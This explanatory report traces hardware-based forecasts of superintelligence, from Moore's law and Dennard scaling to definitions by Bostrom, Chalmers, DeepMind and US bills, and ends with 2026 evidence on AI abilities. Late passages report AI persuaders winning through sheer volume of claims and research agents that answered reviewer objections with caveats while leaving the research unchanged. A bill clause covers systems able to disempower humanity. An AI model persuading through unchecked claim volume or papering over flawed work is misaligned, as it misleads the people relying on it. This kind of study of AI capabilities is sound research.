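# Superintelligence: what it means, how Moore's law is used to predict it, and whether progress could stall

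## Processors, Moore's law and how computation is counted

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Since the 1990s several writers have tried to predict when one might arrive, and an influential early method relied on computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power of the human brain and then calculated when computers would match it if they kept improving at their historical rate. He took that rate from Moore's law, usually stated as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This kind of prediction depends on processors continuing to improve, so a lasting slowdown in chip-making could delay the predicted date, perhaps considerably.

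### What a processor does

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire a few transistors together into a logic gate, a circuit that takes inputs of 1 or 0 and produces a single output. For example, an AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. Larger arrangements of gates can add, multiply and compare numbers. A processor is a chip that uses these circuits to carry out a program's instructions, in time with a clock. A 4-gigahertz clock ticks four billion times a second.

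The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) traces computer switches from mechanical relays in the 1940s through vacuum tubes and individual transistors to integrated circuits, in which the components and their wiring share one piece of silicon. Each change reduced the cost, time and energy needed for a given function. Fairchild Semiconductor announced the first silicon integrated circuit in 1961. The circuit had four transistors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, and by 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than ten billion on a chip.

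A general-purpose processor has a small number of powerful cores (the units that execute instructions), each working through its own stream of instructions. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which involves repeating the same calculation for every point on a screen. Training an AI system also consists largely of repeating a few calculations on very many numbers, and GPUs are now the main hardware for it.

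### Operations and operations per second

The basic unit of computation is the operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For scientific work and AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Papers from the 1990s often use a looser unit, "ops", which means operations per second without specifying the kind of operation. Bostrom, for example, put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, or 1.5 trillion operations per second.

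FLOP counts the total number of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s measures how many are performed each second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, and a machine a tenth as fast can perform the same total in ten days. Developers describe the training of an AI model by a total, its training compute, because a slower machine can finish the same job if it runs for longer. Estimates of the brain's computing power are rates because they concern what a machine would have to do each second to keep pace with a brain.

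A processor's speed in FLOP/s depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven decimal digits. Newer GPUs often support less precise formats, in which they run faster. Published figures are also usually theoretical peaks, which real programs don't reach because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

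### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild, described the trend now called Moore's law in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, larger circuits are so likely to contain defects that too many chips have to be thrown away, and the cost per component rises again. The number of components at which each was cheapest was about 50 in 1965, and Moore observed that it had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

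Moore extrapolated from only five data points, the first of them a single transistor. His forecast still came close. By 1975 Intel, which he had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained where the doublings had come from. Annual doubling since 1959 had increased the number of components on a chip about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, for a combined factor of about 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant leaving less of the silicon empty. This last source was nearly exhausted, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost as tightly as geometry allowed. Moore thought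 cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the rate to fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore was right about the new rate, though partly for the wrong reason. The charge-coupled memories failed commercially because background radiation caused errors in them, and Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, points out that the slowdown therefore came almost at once instead of around 1980. Mollick also argues that Moore's law is a succession of different laws, each replacing the last when the industry changed. This matters for extrapolation because a rule that people revise whenever it begins to fail will seem more reliable than any single version of it was. Chipmakers also adopted the law as a target and planned their research around it, so it has lasted partly because of their effort and spending. No physical principle guarantees that the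 doublings will continue.

Both of Moore's statements are about the number of components on a chip, or loosely its density, not its speed. In 1965, "components" included resistors and capacitors as well as transistors. The popular version of the law, in which performance doubles every eighteen months, is usually attributed to David House, an Intel executive who reasoned in 1975 that chips would gain from both more and faster transistors.

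More transistors give a faster computer only if designers find a use for them. The computer architect John Hennessy (2019) put the improvement in microprocessors at about 1.4-fold a year for over forty years, or roughly a millionfold, and divided it among four sources:

| Source of the gain | Change | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the numbers handled at once | 8 to 64 bits | 4 |
| Instructions completed per clock tick | from one every 4–10 ticks to four or more per tick | 10–20 |
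| Cores per processor | 1 to 32 | 32 |
| Clock rate | 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz | 1,300 |

The first three rows are ways of using extra transistors, and together they contribute about as much as the last row. The clock rate rose partly because of design and partly because transistors became faster as they shrank.

### Dennard scaling

The reason that smaller transistors were faster is a set of rules called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, considered what happens to the standard type of transistor when engineers divide all of its dimensions by some factor κ, divide the voltage by κ as well, and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, so it works as before on a smaller scale. The consequences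 follow in a few steps:

- The current falls by κ, and so does the capacitance, i.e., the amount of charge that a circuit must collect for each volt.
- The time a circuit takes to switch is voltage times capacitance divided by current. It falls by κ, so the circuit is κ times faster.
- The power a circuit uses is voltage times current. It falls by κ².
- The area of the circuit also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

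To test the rules, Dennard and his colleagues built transistors at two sizes, with κ = 5. Once they had rescaled voltage and current by five, the electrical behaviour of the small transistors matched that of the large ones. However, the voltage needed to turn a transistor fully off did not shrink with the device, and they identified current leakage through switched-off transistors as a particular concern for memory chips.

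According to the National Research Council, κ was typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next. Since 1.4² is about 2, each generation fit twice as many transistors in the same area, and each transistor switched about 1.4 times as fast, for the same total power. If designers could use every transistor, the chip's capacity would grow about 2.7-fold per generation. With a new generation every two years, capacity would double about every sixteen months, close to House's eighteen.

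Dennard scaling also helped keep Moore's law going. Transistors give off heat, and a chip with ever more of them would eventually melt if the heat per unit of area kept rising. For this reason, Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) describes the scaling rules as necessary, though not sufficient, for the decades of doubling. The rules stopped holding in the early 2000s, and since then smaller transistors have not automatically been faster.

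### Computing power per dollar

When Bostrom wrote his paper, density and speed had risen together for so long that people used "Moore's law" for either. He noted that this might not last, because engineers might find ways to increase computing power without making transistors smaller. In a note to the paper, he proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. A postscript of August 2000 supported this with the example of Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was planning that would exceed 10^15 ops by linking a very large number of processors, none of them dramatically faster than its predecessors. Bostrom argued that if a buyer can connect thousands of processors, superintelligence depends on how much computing power someone can buy for, say, 100 million dollars, rather than on the speed of each processor.

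This quantity is usually called price-performance. Bostrom's paper gives two examples. The US government had ordered a supercomputer of 3 × 10^12 ops for $94 million, or about 32,000 operations per second per dollar. A later order, for delivery in 2000, bought 10^13 ops for $85 million, or about 118,000 per dollar. Price-performance rose by a factor of 3.7 between the two orders, before correcting for inflation. Calculating it doesn't require transistor counts. A project's computing power is its price-performance multiplied by its budget, so it can get a faster machine by waiting for better chips or by spending more.

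Bostrom kept the name "Moore's law" for his restated version because he considered it basically the same idea. Sharing the name is less convenient now that the two trends can diverge, so this report uses "Moore's law" for the growth in transistors per chip and "price-performance" for the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, found in *Trends in GPU price-performance* that the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 2.46 years, somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. For 2023 to 2025 it estimated 1.7 years, using a different measure of performance and weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Reports of a doubling time for price-performance should therefore specify the chips, the measure of performance and what the price includes. The Our World in Data series, for example, includes only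 the purchase of the chip and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

### From a doubling time to a date

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its level after t years is the present level multiplied by 2^(t / doubling time). Setting this equal to some threshold and solving for t gives the number of years until the quantity reaches it:

years = doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

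The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two levels is the number of doublings that separate them. For example, when Moore made his first forecast in 1965, Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components. A chip with 65,536 components has 1,024 times as many. Doubling ten times multiplies a number by 1,024, so log2(1,024) = 10. Counting from 1965, ten doublings take until 1975 if each takes one year, or until 1985 if each takes two.

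The formula is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. Doubling the threshold adds only one doubling time to the wait, and raising it tenfold adds about 3.3, or 6.6 years if the doubling time is two years. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the required hardware by a factor of ten or a hundred and still get a date within a decade or so of the right one. But an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant until the threshold is reached. If growth stops before then, the formula still gives a date, but the threshold is never reached.

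The hardware argument for superintelligence applies this formula in four steps:

1. Define the target, i.e., what a machine would have to be able to do.
2. Estimate the computing power that such a machine needs, usually by estimating what the human brain has.
3. Extrapolate the growth of computing power from its present level.
4. Read off the year in which the extrapolated line crosses the estimate.

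The result is a date for sufficient hardware. To predict superintelligence, Bostrom needed two further claims. He argued that researchers could obtain the software by learning how the brain is organised and how it learns. He also argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, partly because AIs would help to build better AIs and partly because faster processors would make an AI think faster even if its software stayed the same.

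## Definitions that measure superintelligence against the best human brains

Nearly all writers on superintelligence define it by comparing a machine with people, but they differ on which people, what range of tasks, and how far the machine must surpass them. They also disagree about whether a mind becomes more intelligent by running faster or by working in many copies at once. That disagreement affects any prediction based on Moore's law, because better hardware can provide speed and copies even without better algorithms.

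### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument depends on the word "all", because it would fail for a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines.

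In the extracts collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", i.e. to carry out very many operations at once. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

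### Bostrom's definition of 1998

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three fields that this must cover: social skills, creativity in science, and general wisdom.

"Much smarter" rules out a machine that is only slightly better than the best people. Bostrom doesn't give a number for the gap or a way to measure it. In a field with clear scores, such as chess, a reader could choose a margin, but wisdom has no comparable scale.

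"The best human brains" sets the standard at the top of human ability rather than the average. The natural reading is that the standard varies by field, so a machine is compared with the best physicists in physics and the best negotiators in negotiation. Because no one is the best at everything, a machine that only equalled the top performer in each field would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived. It would still not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be much smarter than those people in their own fields.

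"Practically every field" rules out specialised systems. "Practically" allows some exceptions, but Bostrom doesn't specify how many, or how important they can be. The share of fields in which a machine fails also depends on how human activity is divided. A machine with poor social skills fails in 0.1% of fields if there are a thousand, but in 5% if there are twenty. Bostrom partly settles the matter by naming three fields, all of them difficult to test. A machine that lacked any of the three would be hard to fit under his definition.

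Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what it would run on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. This suits a forecast based on hardware, because the forecaster only has to consider what the system can do.

Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition, even though both can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Deciding whether a group is an intellect is harder than checking whether it can hold a conversation, and Bostrom gives no test for it. He accepts networked computers, so an intellect can have many parts, but presumably they have to work together closely enough to respond as one system.

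### Weak and strong superintelligence

In the same paper, Bostrom used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster than a brain. He argued that faster processors would speed up a human-level AI even if nobody improved its software. Ten doublings of processor speed would make the AI about 1,000 times as fast. This would take fifteen years if speed doubled every eighteen months, or twenty years if it doubled every two years. Better hardware alone can therefore turn a human-level AI into a weak superintelligence, but the AI would stop getting faster this way if processor speeds stopped improving.

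In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom added "strong superintelligence", which is functionally superior to human intelligence as well as faster. His example is an upload, a detailed computer copy of one person's brain. An upload on a fast computer would at first work the same way as the original brain, so it would be only weakly superintelligent. To make it strongly superintelligent, someone would have to improve its architecture.

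Weak superintelligence may not meet Bostrom's own main definition, which requires an intellect to be much smarter than the best human brains. He seems to treat speed as a kind of smartness, since he describes an AI as getting "smarter" when its hardware gets faster. This is partly reasonable, since most people would consider someone who solves a problem in an hour better at it than someone who needs a month. But some problems are too hard for nearly everyone, however long they spend on them, and a fast mind with ordinary abilities might never solve those.

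### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Performance is easier to test than smartness. Taken literally, replacing "the best human brains" with "humans" lowers the standard, because a machine could greatly exceed most people in a field without exceeding its leading experts. The phrase "of interest" allows readers to ignore fields nobody cares about.

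Bostrom also divided superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects that work together. Adding members improves it, and so does organising them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

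Speed superintelligence is the earlier weak superintelligence under a new name. Quality superintelligence resembles the strong kind, but it need not be faster than a person. It need not even be better than a person at ordinary tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers virtually all domains. Collective superintelligence is a larger change from 1998, when Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. A group can now qualify in principle if it performs far better than present organisations.

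The guide illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with a search for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, because they would mostly repeat each other's work. A group gains most when its members can divide a task into parts and do them at the same time, but it loses some of the gain to communication. The guide concludes that a comparable fast mind could do anything a group could do, and do it at least as well. One possible exception is that members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try several approaches one after another.

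The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls their "direct reach", meaning the tasks they are good at, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually create the others. On this view, which form comes first may not matter much in the long run, though it does matter for predicting when the first one will arrive.

### Chalmers's AI+ and AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and separated three levels:

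- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond human level. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The comparison with a mouse defines how far AI++ must exceed human intelligence only if intelligence has a scale on which distances are meaningful. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some test and the most intelligent human scores 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if distance means the difference between two scores, but at 10,000 if it means their ratio. Chalmers notes a related problem, that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as the logarithm. The measure therefore has to agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements about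 who or what is more intelligent.

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property that can be measured. In reply, Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion in terms of particular abilities. The restated argument needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create systems that program better still. It also needs other abilities that people care about and that grow along with the first, which has to be checked for each ability separately. Chalmers thinks that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom. Wisdom is one of the three fields Bostrom names, so a machine could go through an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's restated sense without becoming superintelligent in Bostrom's.

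Chalmers also makes two stipulations that set his definition apart. First, he treats intelligence and speed as independent, so a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. Second, he fixes the human baseline at current human standards. Otherwise, people with brain implants, who would still count as human, could keep raising the level a machine has to exceed.

### The Legg-Hutter score

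Chalmers assumed for the sake of argument that a measure of intelligence exists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one in 2007. They score an agent (anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them) by its average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. In symbols, the score Υ of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ.

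- An environment is a set of rules that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action. It is computable if a computer program could simulate it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, i.e. the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

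The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of program length. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by excelling at one complicated task. To score highly, it must do well in many environments, especially the simplest.

The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which works as follows:

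1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones a higher probability.
2. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses and over as much of the future as its designer has told it to consider.

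*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI is the best agent only on average, so a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests. The paper is mostly from Google DeepMind, and Legg and Hutter are among its authors.

No computer can run AIXI, however large it is, because the agent has infinitely many hypotheses to consider and no program can calculate K(μ) in general. Trying every program in order of length won't reliably find the shortest one that simulates an environment, because some programs run forever and, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no general method can identify them. A short program that is still running after a year might finish tomorrow with the right output or never finish, so the search can't rule it out. Since K also appears in the Legg-Hutter formula, nobody can calculate an exact score for a person or a language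 model either. Researchers can formulate algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues describe these as still impractical. In the simplest versions, steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computation.

Even a computable version of the score would not settle what counts as superintelligent, because it averages over all possible worlds rather than measuring ability in the one people live in. Simulating other people would take an enormously long program, so environments that contain them get a tiny weight, and social skills barely affect the score except where they come with general ability. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. They use the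 score to argue that intelligence is a continuum extending far above the human level, and do not apply it literally. Their argument implies that a definition of superintelligence can be approximate as long as the threshold it sets is well above human-level AI.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with groups of experts

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level in *Levels of AGI*, a 2024 framework by Morris and colleagues that has five levels of AGI. They describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as similar to the framework's top level, except that they compare the system with large groups of experts, on virtually all tasks, rather than with individual experts. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts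 the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

They chose groups because an AI system can run as millions of instances at once, as today's language models do. Comparing one system with one person would require deciding whether a million instances count as one system or a million. That decision matters less when the standard is very high.

They make the bar concrete by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, available in 2010. The group is about as large as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform it, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Ten thousand experts working for ten years amount to 100,000 expert-years, which an ASI would have to surpass within about a year.

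The definition includes a date for the same reason that Chalmers fixes his baseline. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard of "what humans can do" keeps rising. In the extreme case, a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one to do it for them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to build one. The date restricts only the humans' technology, and the AI can use whatever is available to it.

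They also considered defining ASI as a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They reject this definition, which they call "human obsolescence", for two reasons. It could set the bar much higher, since people with AI help might keep adding something useful for a long time. It also wrongly suggests that people would have no role left. Even if they had no thinking to contribute, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

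A practical weakness of the chosen definition is that nobody can assemble the group. The nearest real comparison is what large research fields achieved in the decade after 2010, but their members were not especially well coordinated. The definition also differs from Bostrom's. A system could meet his by being much smarter than the best individual in every field, yet achieve less than 30,000 experts do together. Another system could outperform the group by running many instances, even if none were smarter than a good expert. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could fall between their two terms. They think one that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

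### Definitions in public statements and bills

In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed a Statement on Superintelligence. Its central demand, as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), was "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". To enforce such a ban, a government would have to decide which systems it covers.

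Sanders, a US senator, and Representative Greg Casar proposed an answer in September 2026. In a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways:

- a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so
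- a system with sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

They had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The words "match or exceed" set a much lower bar than any of the academic definitions of superintelligence. A system that only equals human performance would qualify, so what DeepMind's researchers call AGI could be an illegal superintelligence under the bill. "A broad range" also covers less than "practically every field", and the summary doesn't specify whether "human" means a typical person or an expert. A low bar makes some sense in a ban, since a regulator would want to act before a system was far beyond human control. But the vagueness could have serious consequences, because the sponsors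 propose prison sentences of up to 20 years. The clause on disempowerment has no breadth requirement, so a system with a fairly narrow set of dangerous skills could fall under it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced an earlier bill, S. 2938, in 2025. According to an unofficial summary by Congress Docket, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. None of the academic definitions requires a system to operate for long periods without supervision. The bill separately defines an "advanced" AI system as one whose developers used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Officials can check training compute much more easily than superhuman performance, but compute doesn't measure what a system can do.

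### Three test cases

The table below shows these differences using three example machines, one per column. The first is a chess engine that beats every human player. The second is a mind with ordinary human abilities that runs 1,000 times as fast as a brain. The third is a million digital copies of one expert, such as a chemist, all running at normal speed.

| Definition | Chess engine | Human-level mind at 1,000 times speed | A million copies of one expert |
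|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Only if speed counts as surpassing | Only if the group counts as one machine |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | Yes, in the weak sense | Probably not |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Yes, as speed superintelligence | Yes, if it is organised well enough |
| Chalmers | No | No | Probably not |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Yes | Yes |

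These definitions all exclude chess engines, because they are superhuman in only one field. The Legg-Hutter score also gives little credit for chess, because it halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it. A program that simulates chess with a competent opponent would take at least hundreds of bits, so perfect play would add almost nothing to an agent's total.

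The definitions classify the fast mind differently. It would have 1,000 years of thinking time in one calendar year and could get through a forty-year career in about fifteen days. Bostrom accepts it as a weak or speed superintelligence, while Chalmers classes it as AI, the lowest of his levels, because speed doesn't count in his scheme. It would also qualify under the bill from Sanders and Casar, but so would the same mind at normal speed, because it already matches human performance. The Legg-Hutter formula doesn't measure time. The agent and the environment take turns, so a faster mind scores higher only if it uses the extra time to choose better actions.

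DeepMind's definition allows a comparison of the amounts of work. Over ten calendar years, the fast mind would have 10,000 years of thinking time, while the group would have at least 100,000 expert-years. The mind would fall short even if it never slept, which would give it about four times as many working hours in a year as a person with a full-time job. It would be further behind if it finished in a tenth of the time. The comparison is rough, because one mind loses no time to meetings and could study many subjects in 10,000 years. But its experiments would take as long as anyone else's, which Genewein and colleagues include among the limits on any ASI because the physical world runs in real time.

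The million copies have more than enough working time, since in one year they could do as much work as 100,000 experts do in ten. Genewein and colleagues also expressly allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances. But the copies' knowledge is narrower, because a million copies of a chemist know only what one chemist knows, while the human group can recruit specialists from the whole population. The copies could retrain in other subjects, and digital minds might share what they learn far more easily than people can. Whether the copies meet the definition depends on how well they can do both.

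It also depends on how much a large group gains from extra members. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. On those numbers, total output hardly changed. The reader blamed poor organisation, and others replied that early scientists had made the easiest discoveries. The figures are weak evidence, because they come from a forum comment that didn't include the underlying data. But either explanation would also limit the copies, which would need organising and would face the same hard problems.

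Bostrom's 1998 definition is less clear on this case. Anyone could have a real-time conversation with one of the copies, so his objection to counting the scientific community as a superintelligence doesn't apply in the same way. But that person would be talking to a single chemist, who is no smarter than the original. Chalmers considers something close to the last two cases, emulated brains that run on faster hardware or in large clusters. He suggests that they might create AI+ much sooner than people could, which makes them a route to greater intelligence and not yet an example of it.

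These verdicts determine whether the hardware argument can give a date for superintelligence itself. The fast mind needs about 1,000 times as many operations per second as one human-level mind, and the million copies need a million times as many. That is ten and twenty doublings beyond human level, which would take 20 and 40 years at a doubling time of two years if the budget and the software stayed the same. Someone who accepts speed or collective superintelligence can put these figures into the formula for an arrival date. There is no such figure for Chalmers's AI++, because an estimate of the human brain's computing power doesn't show how much a better kind of mind requires.

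## How the AI systems of 2026 compare with the definition, and how wording moves forecast dates

Bostrom named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as fields in which a superintelligence must be much smarter than the best human brains. By late 2026 researchers had some evidence on all three, which showed AI systems beating experts at some tasks and doing clearly worse at others. On this evidence, the systems don't meet his definition.

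### Persuasion

Persuasion is a social skill that is fairly easy to test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments and registered their plans in advance. In the first three, paid participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

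| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for that charity.

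The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Someone who counts speed as a form of intelligence, as Bostrom does, can treat the AI's advantage as superhuman performance at one social skill, but Chalmers, who separates speed from intelligence, would have much less reason to do so.

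When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments used written conversations between strangers, so they don't show how an AI would compare with an experienced negotiator or politician.

### Mathematics, research and judgement

AI systems have also produced new mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof by an OpenAI system about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of these include versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is interesting.

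Open-ended research is harder to check, because the researcher has to choose what to try and notice when it isn't working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do such research, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and rented GPUs for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

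The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and did nearly all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to those of the human authors, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers available to them raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the papers, even though they needed to change the research.

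Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, although later models may do better. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every technical obstacle but one, so even specialists misjudged which part would be difficult.

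There is no accepted test of wisdom, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has begun to test judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are narrow substitutes for a test of general wisdom, but the results suggest the same conclusion as the rejected papers.

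Training probably explains much of the difference between mathematics and judgement. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good outputs, so they need a way to recognise them. A program can quickly check a proof or test code. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree afterwards.

### How long a task an AI can complete

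METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares AI systems with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use estimates.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each.
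3. METR fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time.

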